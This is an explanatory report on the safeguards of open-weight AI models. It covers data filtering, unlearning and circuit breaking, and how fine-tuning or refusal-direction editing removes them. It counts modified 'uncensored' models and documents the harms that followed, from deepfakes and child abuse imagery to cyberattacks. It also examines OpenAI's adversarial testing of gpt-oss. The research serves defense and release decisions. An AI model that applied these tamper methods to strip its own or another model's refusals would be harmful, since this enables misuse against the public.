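The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered-out subjects, for up to 10,000 steps. For comparison, they applied two late edits to the unfiltered model. One was circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which scrambles the activations that harmful text produces. The other combined circuit breaking with training against simulated disturbances of the activations.

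Before any tampering, the late edits looked slightly better on the multiple-choice test than filtering did. But under fine-tuning, the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as models with late edits. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

Filtering did worse against one kind of tampering, in which the researchers searched for disturbances to a model's activations that would make it answer correctly. The filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their scores on questions without visible answer options did not. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suspect that the disturbances brought out tricks for multiple-choice tests more than knowledge of biology. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected models better against this attack than filtering alone.

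### The cost of teaching the subject again

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs costs about $50. By that estimate, filtering fails the test of cheap removal because it can be undone for less than the $1,000 limit.

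The estimate assumes that the modifier already has suitable training text. The need for that text is the biggest difference between filtering and a late edit. Ten unrelated examples brought back most of what RMU had hidden, because the knowledge was still in the weights. With a filtered model, someone has to find the missing material, judge whether it is accurate and prepare it for training. O'Brien and colleagues think this work could become the main obstacle, and they point out that even the fairly harmless material in WMDP was expensive to put together. But nobody has measured how good the training text must be, and a mediocre collection might be enough.

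If the removed data is public, training the model on it can mostly undo the filtering. Maiwald and colleagues tested this on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as ordinary language models learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data from which they had removed all known viral proteins. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses and left their other abilities nearly intact. Training on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but the most expensive case took only 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, or $47 to $79.

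These results matter because the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two well-known open-weight biology models, rely on leaving many viral sequences out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues describe earlier work in which another group trained one such model on excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities. That group had no unfiltered version for comparison, so it couldn't tell how much of the filter's effect the training had undone.

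### Information supplied in the prompt

A model trained without dangerous material can still use that material when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions, each based on the abstract of a research paper, and asked them with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. A model connected to a search engine could get the same help without anyone changing its weights.

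Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with how a model processes text on the subject, whatever its source. Models with this edit often failed to answer even when the prompt contained the answer. But fine-tuning removes circuit breaking, and no defense in the study, alone or combined, held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the question.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for a paper can also read it. This argument is more convincing for a small model answering one question at a time than for a capable model that can combine many papers and explain them to a beginner.

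### Finer filters and larger models

Removing whole documents is crude because a single page can mix subjects. A web page about genetically modified crops might have two sentences on hepatitis vaccines, and a filter must either keep those sentences or lose the page. It is also hard to decide where a subject ends. For an experiment on removing biology, *Beyond Data Filtering* compares a weak filter that drops only Wikipedia's biology articles with a strict one that also drops its articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

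Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the largest model matched an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing power. Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models.

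Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. They also proposed a cheaper way to get a similar result, which adds small modules to the model and directs much of what it learns about each sensitive subject into that subject's module. Deleting a module leaves something close to a model trained on filtered data, so a developer could publish that version and keep the full one for trusted users. However, their fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens, and they expect a larger one to recover part of the missing ability.

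Larger models aren't necessarily harder to reteach, even though filtering affects them more. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model needed before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. They also tested RMU on top of filtering, and their own method, which adds suppression during training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, their method takes one step in reverse on documents the filter had removed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how many million tokens it took to undo each defense.

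| Weights | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Document filtering alone failed after about 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of a short novel, and was no more durable in larger models. Suppression did become more durable with model size, and in the largest model it lasted about two million tokens, 20 times as long as filtering. That is still only the length of a few hundred research papers.

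These figures aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which look far better, because the two tests measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by picking up their style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer specialist questions. When Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models well past this point, the suppressed models were still worse at medical exam questions than the ones with document filtering alone, but by the end they were no worse than the ones with token filtering.

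The choice of test also affects how much filtering outperforms unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much medical text as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. The evidence that filtering whole documents beats late edits by a factor of ten or more therefore comes mainly from one study of one subject. The 2026 language-model experiments also used smaller models than O'Brien and colleagues, so they don't show how filtering would work at the size of today's leading open-weight models. Casper and colleagues point out that larger models may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, and would then need stricter filtering.

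### The same behavior from different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can relearn a capability quickly even after later training has removed it from the model's behavior. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically, which is the best result unlearning could achieve, judged by behavior. Yet when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

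They also trained a model from random weights to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. All three models behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference must come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept from its earlier training.

This suggests a compromise between unlearning and filtering. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then trains a fresh model to imitate the result, a process known as distillation. The new model learns the old model's behavior but little of the knowledge still hidden in the old weights. This works less well if the unlearning was poor, since the new model copies those faults too.

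Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried resetting the old one partway:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets their size, and α sets how much of the old model to erase. The model is unchanged when α is 0 and is completely replaced by random weights when α and β are both 1. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α gives more resistance but needs more repair.

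At its strongest setting, this method matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas a filter has to check all of it. At the same ratio, applying the method to a model that cost $4.2 million to train, a rough estimate for gpt-oss-120b, would cost $2.5 million to $3.4 million. That is expensive for a safeguard, but many developers already distill large models into smaller ones to reduce running costs, and unlearning first would add little to what they already spend.

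The evidence for this method is still limited. The clearest results come from very small models trained to forget Korean or multiplication, under attacks of at most 500 steps. On a Google model with two billion weights, the method made WMDP knowledge harder to recover but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired this model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as its original training.

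### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering out offensive or generally harmful text can backfire. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different mixtures of web text, gave them all the same safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school math. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Training data | Harmful requests answered |
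|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus unsafe text rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

The model that had read only the safest text did worst. Maini and colleagues think it had never learned to recognize harmful requests, and that carefully exposing a model to unsafe material works better than removing it all. They reduced the rate further, to about 8%, by marking unsafe passages in the training data with a warning tag, which also lets users steer the model away from such text as it writes. Someone running their own copy of the model could leave out the steering. The math training also used only harmless data. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models with harmful fine-tuning, the filtered ones did not consistently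 resist it better than the unfiltered ones.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest why filtering worked in biology and not here. Technical knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't infer most of them. But a model doesn't need special facts to be toxic or compliant. It can insult someone with words it learned from ordinary text, and a few examples are enough to show it how. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits how quickly fine-tuning removes refusals.

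Some technical subjects will also be hard to filter. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing a whole field of science seems to work better than removing a narrow topic within one, perhaps because a model can piece the narrow topic together from related material. It is unclear how a developer could remove knowledge of how to attack computer systems while keeping the knowledge needed to defend them.

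A filtered model still needs to respond sensibly when people ask about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. Models trained with token removal learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing medical questions twice as often. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

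### Filtered image data

Developers of image generators filter training data too. Stability AI removed explicit images from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people, so the company loosened it for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

Filtering may work less well for image generators than in biology. Users can customize an image generator with only a few pictures, and the method doesn't require the model to have seen the subject before. Liu and Zhang's results on art styles suggest that such training adds new knowledge as well as restoring old knowledge. Teaching a model a body of technical knowledge, by contrast, may take thousands of documents. Filtering could still stop a model from producing unwanted content by accident, or for users who never modify it.

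### What developers filter

Rathi and Radford report that most leading developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, now do some basic filtering for safety. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Chinese organization Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, calls filtering one of the most durable defenses available, though not a complete one. Its reasoning is that nobody can reactivate an ability the model never learned.

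OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o, which target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The researchers then removed refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut in this way. The two models did about equally well on biology tests.

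This is a weak test of filtering. It mainly shows that halving the biology data made little difference, and a model trained on half of a very large collection can still learn most of what is in it. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document, even if that meant losing many harmless ones. The two models in this test also differed in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect.

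A developer's statement that it filtered its training data is therefore little evidence of how well the safeguard will last. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed what several leading developers had published about their filtering and found that none gave precise details of what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result.

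## Who removes safeguards in practice, and what harm has followed?

A fairly small number of people modify open-weight models and publish the results, and many more download the modified versions. The strongest evidence of harm concerns sexual images of women and children. Hackers also use open-weight models, but there is little public evidence that removing safeguards has helped them. Evidence on terrorism and weapons consists mostly of claims and demonstrations.

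### Counting the modified models

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR counted only models whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals, a method that grew out of Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) put the number at about 7,000 in November 2025, based on the words people use to search for such models.

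These counts used different terms, so the lower figure for July 2026 does not mean the number fell. The tenfold rise NPR reports is better evidence of a trend.

All three figures depend on how uploaders label their models. They exclude models whose labels don't indicate that safeguards were removed, and they may count the same model several times if people have uploaded it in different compressed formats. A label also doesn't prove that the removal worked. In one uploader's own tests, a model advertised as having had its safeguards removed still refused 7.5% of harmful requests.

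A hosted model may have no users, so evidence that people run these models has to come from elsewhere. *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* (Vicens, Reuters, January 2026) describes a 293-day study by two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys. They found thousands of servers running open-weight language models outside the large AI companies' platforms, and hundreds of these models had lost their safeguards. The study shows that people run models without safeguards, but running one is not a crime, and the researchers described more potential misuse than proven misuse. A survey of servers also can't detect models on people's laptops.

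### What the platform allows and what it has removed

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It is unclear how this applies to a model that answers every request, since whoever removed its refusals may not have intended any of these uses.

In early October 2026, the platform took down a model whose uploader had marketed it for offensive hacking. When Stokel-Walker checked in November, the same uploader still offered other unrestricted models, one of which required users to accept conditions before downloading. Other uploaders were still advertising models for cyberattacks. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

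Rules about a model's purpose are difficult to enforce because two models with the same refusals removed may behave almost identically, even if one uploader advertises hacking and the other free expression. If the platform acts only on the model's description, an uploader can comply by rewriting it.

Stricter enforcement would still have some effect. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that this is very different from offering the finished models to everyone. Deleting those models from platforms would do less to stop committed users, and the developer of a popular removal tool told NPR of plans to keep the tool available if platforms start deleting the models it produces.

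### Why people want models that do not refuse

Security testers are the clearest example of people with a good reason to use models without safeguards. They look for weaknesses by imitating attackers, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests may refuse theirs. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese news report on the same controversy, 何 (2026) reports that Woodward accepts that unrestricted models are effective defensive tools for this work. NPR adds that police may use modified models to simulate possible terrorist attacks, and that some people use them to help catch criminals.

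The developer of the removal tool says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the developer is not a neutral source. The developer also argues that a handful of companies should not decide what everyone else may ask, and that power will become entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models. This political argument does not depend on how many users are researchers.

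Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because whoever releases such a model loses control of it. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the removal method possible, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for a way to let people customize models without removing nearly every restriction.

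Security testers' needs are a good reason to give them access to a model, but a weaker reason to let anyone download it anonymously, because a platform could ask professionals to apply for access.

### One person's work serves every later user

Someone who downloads a model with its safeguards already removed only has to know how to run it, not how to remove them. Removal has also become easier. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that it was once a job for a senior data scientist at a leading laboratory, and that anyone with an internet connection and a $400 laptop can now do it.

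The best figures on how far one person's modifications spread come from image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied a platform popular with people who customize these models. It counted 34,439 models that uploaders had labeled as depicting a celebrity, nearly all meant to produce deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures of identifiable people). Users downloaded these models 14.9 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024.

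Only 2,804 people had uploaded the models, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. Half of the uploaders had shared one model each, while one person had shared 975. Tips from other users totaled only about $1,500, so tips can't have been the main motive for most uploaders.

Hawkins and colleagues suggest that platforms could slow the supply by banning a small group of prolific uploaders, although bans would not remove the copies people already have.

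### Sexual images of real people

Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at 2,083 deepfake models from two widely used families of image generator, and 96% of the models depicted women. They found no sign in any model's description that the person shown had consented. Some of the people were not famous in the usual sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The number of these models that people used to make sexual images is harder to determine. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no images and instead looked for signs of intent in the models' labels and descriptions. Of the celebrity models, 14.5% were labelled "sexy" and well under 1% had an explicit label such as "nude". The true share used for sexual images is probably higher than the labels suggest, because the platform prohibited sexual images of real people, which gave uploaders a reason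 to avoid such words. A model with an innocent label can also produce intimate images if a user asks for them.

The platform's rule covered the sample pictures displayed on its site but did not clearly cover what a model could generate after someone downloaded it, a gap much like the one in Hugging Face's policy on hacking. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter and banned content published without the consent of the people represented, yet the company was hosting nearly 200 deepfake models in December 2024.

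Enforcement worked better when the image platform made it a priority. The platform reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for child sexual abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on it designed to produce photorealistic pictures of minors. But they searched only public models, and offenders also share models privately.

The study is strong evidence that modified models are widely available for making images of people without their consent. It is weaker evidence about safety edits, because most of the uploaders were adding something to a model rather than removing a safeguard. About 80% of the celebrity models used LoRA, which can add a new face to an image generator from a small number of photographs in well under an hour on a consumer computer. The developer may never have tried to prevent the model from drawing the person in question, and couldn't have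 erased every private individual's face in advance.

Permanently removing a model's ability to generate nudity would still help, because it would limit what people could do with a face they add. But the removal would have to survive the customization that adds the face. In Li and colleagues' tests, training on a few pictures of a dog was enough to weaken several methods of erasing nudity.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

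The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it, provides the most detailed public figures on how much of this imagery comes from AI. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443.

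*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The newer figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so they can't be compared with the total of 8,029.

These numbers show that the harm is real and large, but they are a less reliable measure of its growth. If videos increased by more than 3,400 in 2025 and the total by only 14%, still images must have fallen by about a third that year before rising again in 2026. Offenders may have switched from images to videos and back, but the way the IWF finds material could also explain part of the change. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the IWF's video total depends partly on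 where its analysts look and what the public reports. AI-generated material is also still a comparatively small share of all the abuse imagery the IWF deals with, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

Several kinds of evidence link this harm to modified open-weight models. Euronews (2026) reports that IWF researchers saw offenders on the dark web trading custom models and developing them together. The IWF also says that people can fine-tune image generators on photographs of real abuse, which victimizes the survivors again. Casper describes open models as offenders' preferred tool because they run offline, where their output is hard to moderate. The rise in videos in 2025 coincided with the release of many more open video models, though the timing alone doesn't prove a causal link.

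The share of the total that comes from modified open-weight models is unknown. The IWF's headline figures combine images from every kind of AI tool, and NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots with guardrails to make such material. How much a more durable safety edit would have prevented is also unclear. Offenders who train a model on abusive images add new capabilities, so an edit that only hid existing ones would not stop them.

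Children are reporting more manipulated images. A British service that helps them remove sexual images of themselves from the internet received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software, so the figures are a better measure of the harm to children than of AI's role in it.

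### Cybercrime

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were using software originally built for security testing, in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. The NCSC attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to the wide availability of this software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

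This is good evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but it does not show that removing safeguards mattered. The reported statement does not mention modified models. Some attackers were buying access to models through illegal resellers, so open weights were not the only route. Because the software was designed for legitimate testing, many of its requests may look like ordinary security work, which a model might carry out even with its refusal training intact.

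The NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, it said, but gave the typical attacker no new capability. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials had said earlier in November that AI was helping people find software flaws much faster, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

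Laboratory tests give more reason for concern about what modified models could do. In September 2026 Anthropic found that a recent open-weight model could write working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, Stokel-Walker reports. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions. A criminal could presumably get the same compliance, but these tests don't show that any attacks have taken place.

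To show that removing safeguards mattered in a real attack, investigators would need to identify the model the attacker used, establish that someone had modified it, and check whether the original would have refused the same requests. Discussions of removal tools on criminal forums are weaker evidence. Researchers at Alice found a forum user asking how to get around a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommending a removal tool. This exchange shows demand for modified models, but not whether the scam went ahead or the model helped.

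### Terrorism, weapons and the limits of the data

Public evidence of harm is thinnest for the dangers that much of the research on unlearning and data filtering aims to prevent. NPR reports that a person in a chat room supporting the Islamic State group claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research a bombing. In April 2026, a counterterrorism research center demonstrated modified models to members of the US House of Representatives, one of whom warned afterward about weapons of mass destruction. NPR does not report any attack that a modified model made possible.

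Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at the center, is more worried by how some of these models encourage their users than by the information they provide. Hunter described models responding to violent plans with cheerful enthusiasm, which could push an isolated person further toward violence. Such encouragement would be harmful even if the information were already easy to find, and tests like WMDP would miss it because they only measure knowledge.

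The lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A person can run a downloaded model without an internet connection, so its developer receives no record of the requests. Download counts don't reliably measure use, because people may download a model several times without using it or share a single copy with hundreds of others. Sexual images are easier to document because offenders circulate them and analysts can find them. A model's advice on planning a crime may never leave the computer that generated it, and investigators will usually learn of it only if they seize that computer or the user talks.

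## How should a developer decide whether to release weights whose safeguards can be removed?

A developer should judge a release by what the model can do after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further, not by how often the released version refuses. OpenAI applied this principle before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, when it trained a copy to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields.

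### Two tests for the modified model

Suppose D(θ) scores how well a model with weights θ performs a dangerous task. The developer wants to know

K(b) = the highest D(A(θ₁)) over all adaptations A that cost at most b

This is the ability of the most dangerous model that somebody with budget b could make from the released weights θ₁. The developer can then apply two tests:

K(b) < T (absolute risk)

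K(b) − B ≤ m (marginal risk)

T is the level of ability at which the developer considers open release unacceptable. B is what the same person could already achieve with other tools, and m is the largest increase over B that the developer will accept. Trying a limited number of attacks gives only a lower bound on K(b), as it does in tests of defenses.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, covers biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to get it there. In biology, the policy rates a model's capability as High if the model could give a novice meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

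The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They had the in-house methods OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so the test simulates an attacker much more skilled than most people who upload unrestricted models.

Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests brought its refusal rate close to zero without lowering its score on graduate-level science questions. For biology, the researchers also trained it to use a web browser better and gave it specialist material, some of which a novice would probably lack the expertise to assemble. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, in which players break into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They blocked websites that contained the solutions and saw no sign of cheating. OpenAI did not release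 the modified weights.

They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged below High in both fields. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals and also tested three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

### Biology

The table shows how the modified gpt-oss performed on OpenAI's four biology tests. Wallace and colleagues give most of the models' scores only in charts, so the comparisons are in words rather than numbers.

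| Test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge (multiple choice) | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 |
| Written answers about the stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting procedures that are not online | – | Lower | Clearly higher |

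The 80% expert score is for the experts' most common answers, while the 54% score is for an individual expert at the 80th percentile.

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the written answers because it refused to give them. The modified version scored higher than the experts. But it still did worse than the experts at debugging laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that weakness.

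SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. These results are somewhat less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests, where the modified model mostly did worse than o3.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Removing refusals is cheap, and gpt-oss could already use a browser before the extra training. A person with far less money and skill than OpenAI could therefore probably get much of the same improvement, which matters when choosing the budget b.

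### Cybersecurity

Extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability. Its score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. In tests on five simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many steps, no model, including o3, completed an attack without hints.

Removing refusals could not help here, because the original gpt-oss refused none of the cybersecurity tasks. Browsing did not help much either. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts and found something useful in only 4%. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

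The researchers tried several other ways to raise the score, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that an attacker would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional puzzles. That many tries might be practical for someone using their own computers to search public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live network.

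### Did the results justify the release?

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance them. It judged the model's cybersecurity abilities to be well below High. Wallace and colleagues say that these results, along with other considerations, contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The cybersecurity argument is convincing for the time, since a model that can't complete a simple simulated attack is unlikely to carry out a real one alone. The biology argument is weaker because it depends on how dangerous o3 was. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold, but in July 2025, less than a month before releasing gpt-oss, it began treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, so the modified gpt-oss may not have been far below that threshold.

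OpenAI lacked the capacity to give the other open-weight models the same training as gpt-oss, so its comparison underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The marginal risk of gpt-oss was therefore probably smaller than the results suggest.

Other weaknesses in the testing make the model look safer than it may be. The researchers had fairly little training data and gave the model only simple tools. They did not train it further on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which they say might have improved it. Attackers can also return to the same weights years later with better methods, so a test in 2025 can't show how dangerous the model will eventually become. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and some had margins of error of several points, about as large as some of the differences between models.

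### Marginal risk and the rising baseline

Zhang, following Kapoor and colleagues (2024), describes marginal risk as the risk a new model adds beyond that of existing technology. The idea is sensible because, if people can already get the same help from a search engine or another free model, withholding the weights gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm.

The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline, B. A closed model is a doubtful baseline, because its owner can watch for misuse, close accounts and fix weaknesses. OpenAI used the version of o3 without refusals to represent the most someone might get from the closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. The comparison is useful for judging whether gpt-oss was below High, but it doesn't show what people could already do, because the public never had that version of o3. Other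 open-weight models are a better baseline for marginal risk, since nobody can withdraw them.

Even with the right baseline, a series of small increases can add up. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and that developers consider 70 unacceptable. If each new model may exceed the best existing one by up to five points, a model that scores 43 passes. It then becomes the baseline for a model that scores 46. After ten such releases the score is 70, although every developer followed the rule. In general, after n releases the baseline can reach

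Bₙ = B₀ + n · m

which has no upper limit. Wallace and colleagues recognize this danger and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. A developer could also compare each new model with what was available on a fixed date, so that its competitors' releases don't keep raising the baseline.

The test for absolute risk requires someone to choose the limit T, but nobody knows exactly what score on a biology test means a model could help a novice cause a disaster. Still, a limit set before testing is harder to adjust to suit a model the company already wants to release.

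### Few developers publish such tests

To measure marginal risk properly, a developer needs to know what an attacker could do with other companies' models, but there is little public information about this. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported running harmful fine-tuning tests before releasing it.

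They also checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025, and for six image and video generators, most of them commonly used to make deepfakes. The table shows how many reports mentioned each kind of safety measure.

| Measure | Language models (of 10) | Image and video generators (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
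| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies and modified versions | 0 | 0 |

A developer may take a measure without reporting it, so these figures don't show how many companies ran tests in private. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies may also have skipped these measures because effective methods did not exist. They add that private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for open-weight models.

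The survey ended before the release of several important models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, so it has no evidence on how their developers tested them. The case for testing modified versions is at least as strong for newer models. Amazon (2026) says in its announcement of Ergo that customers want open weights so they can run a model on their own hardware or customize it with their own data. If customization is a main reason for the release, testing only the original version misses much of the intended use.

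Outsiders can run the missing tests once a model is public. Anthropic's September 2026 study of a recent open-weight model, for example, included tests with the model's restrictions removed. Such work helps defenders prepare and gives other developers a better baseline, but it comes too late to affect the decision to release that model.

### A shrinking gap to closed models

Older estimates collected by Casper and colleagues put the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Zhang cites a similar estimate from the research institute Epoch AI. By these estimates, if a closed model shows a dangerous ability today, governments and companies have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability.

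Amazon compared eight open-weight models with five closed ones in December 2026. The table gives the best score in each group on six of Amazon's twelve tests. The previous generation consists of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Test | Best open-weight model | Best current closed model | Best previous-generation closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 77.9 | 75.2 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 63.3 | 65.2 | 20.8 |
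| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 31.5 | 69.9 | 31.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (coding) | 20.5 | 72.6 | 7.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (science) | 35.7 | 70.2 | 9.0 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 89.0 | 90.8 | 86.5 |

On all twelve tests, the best open-weight model beat both closed models from the previous generation. Open-weight models have caught up with the current generation on some coding and office tasks, but score less than a third as high as the best closed model on Amazon's test of very long coding tasks, so a single figure in months can't describe the gap well. The comparison also includes no test of dangerous biology or cyberattacks, so a developer would have to measure the gap in those fields separately.

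### The case for release

Some safety research, such as studying how a model works inside, requires access to the model's weights. Much of the evidence on whether safety edits last comes from experiments on open-weight models. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about its model. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

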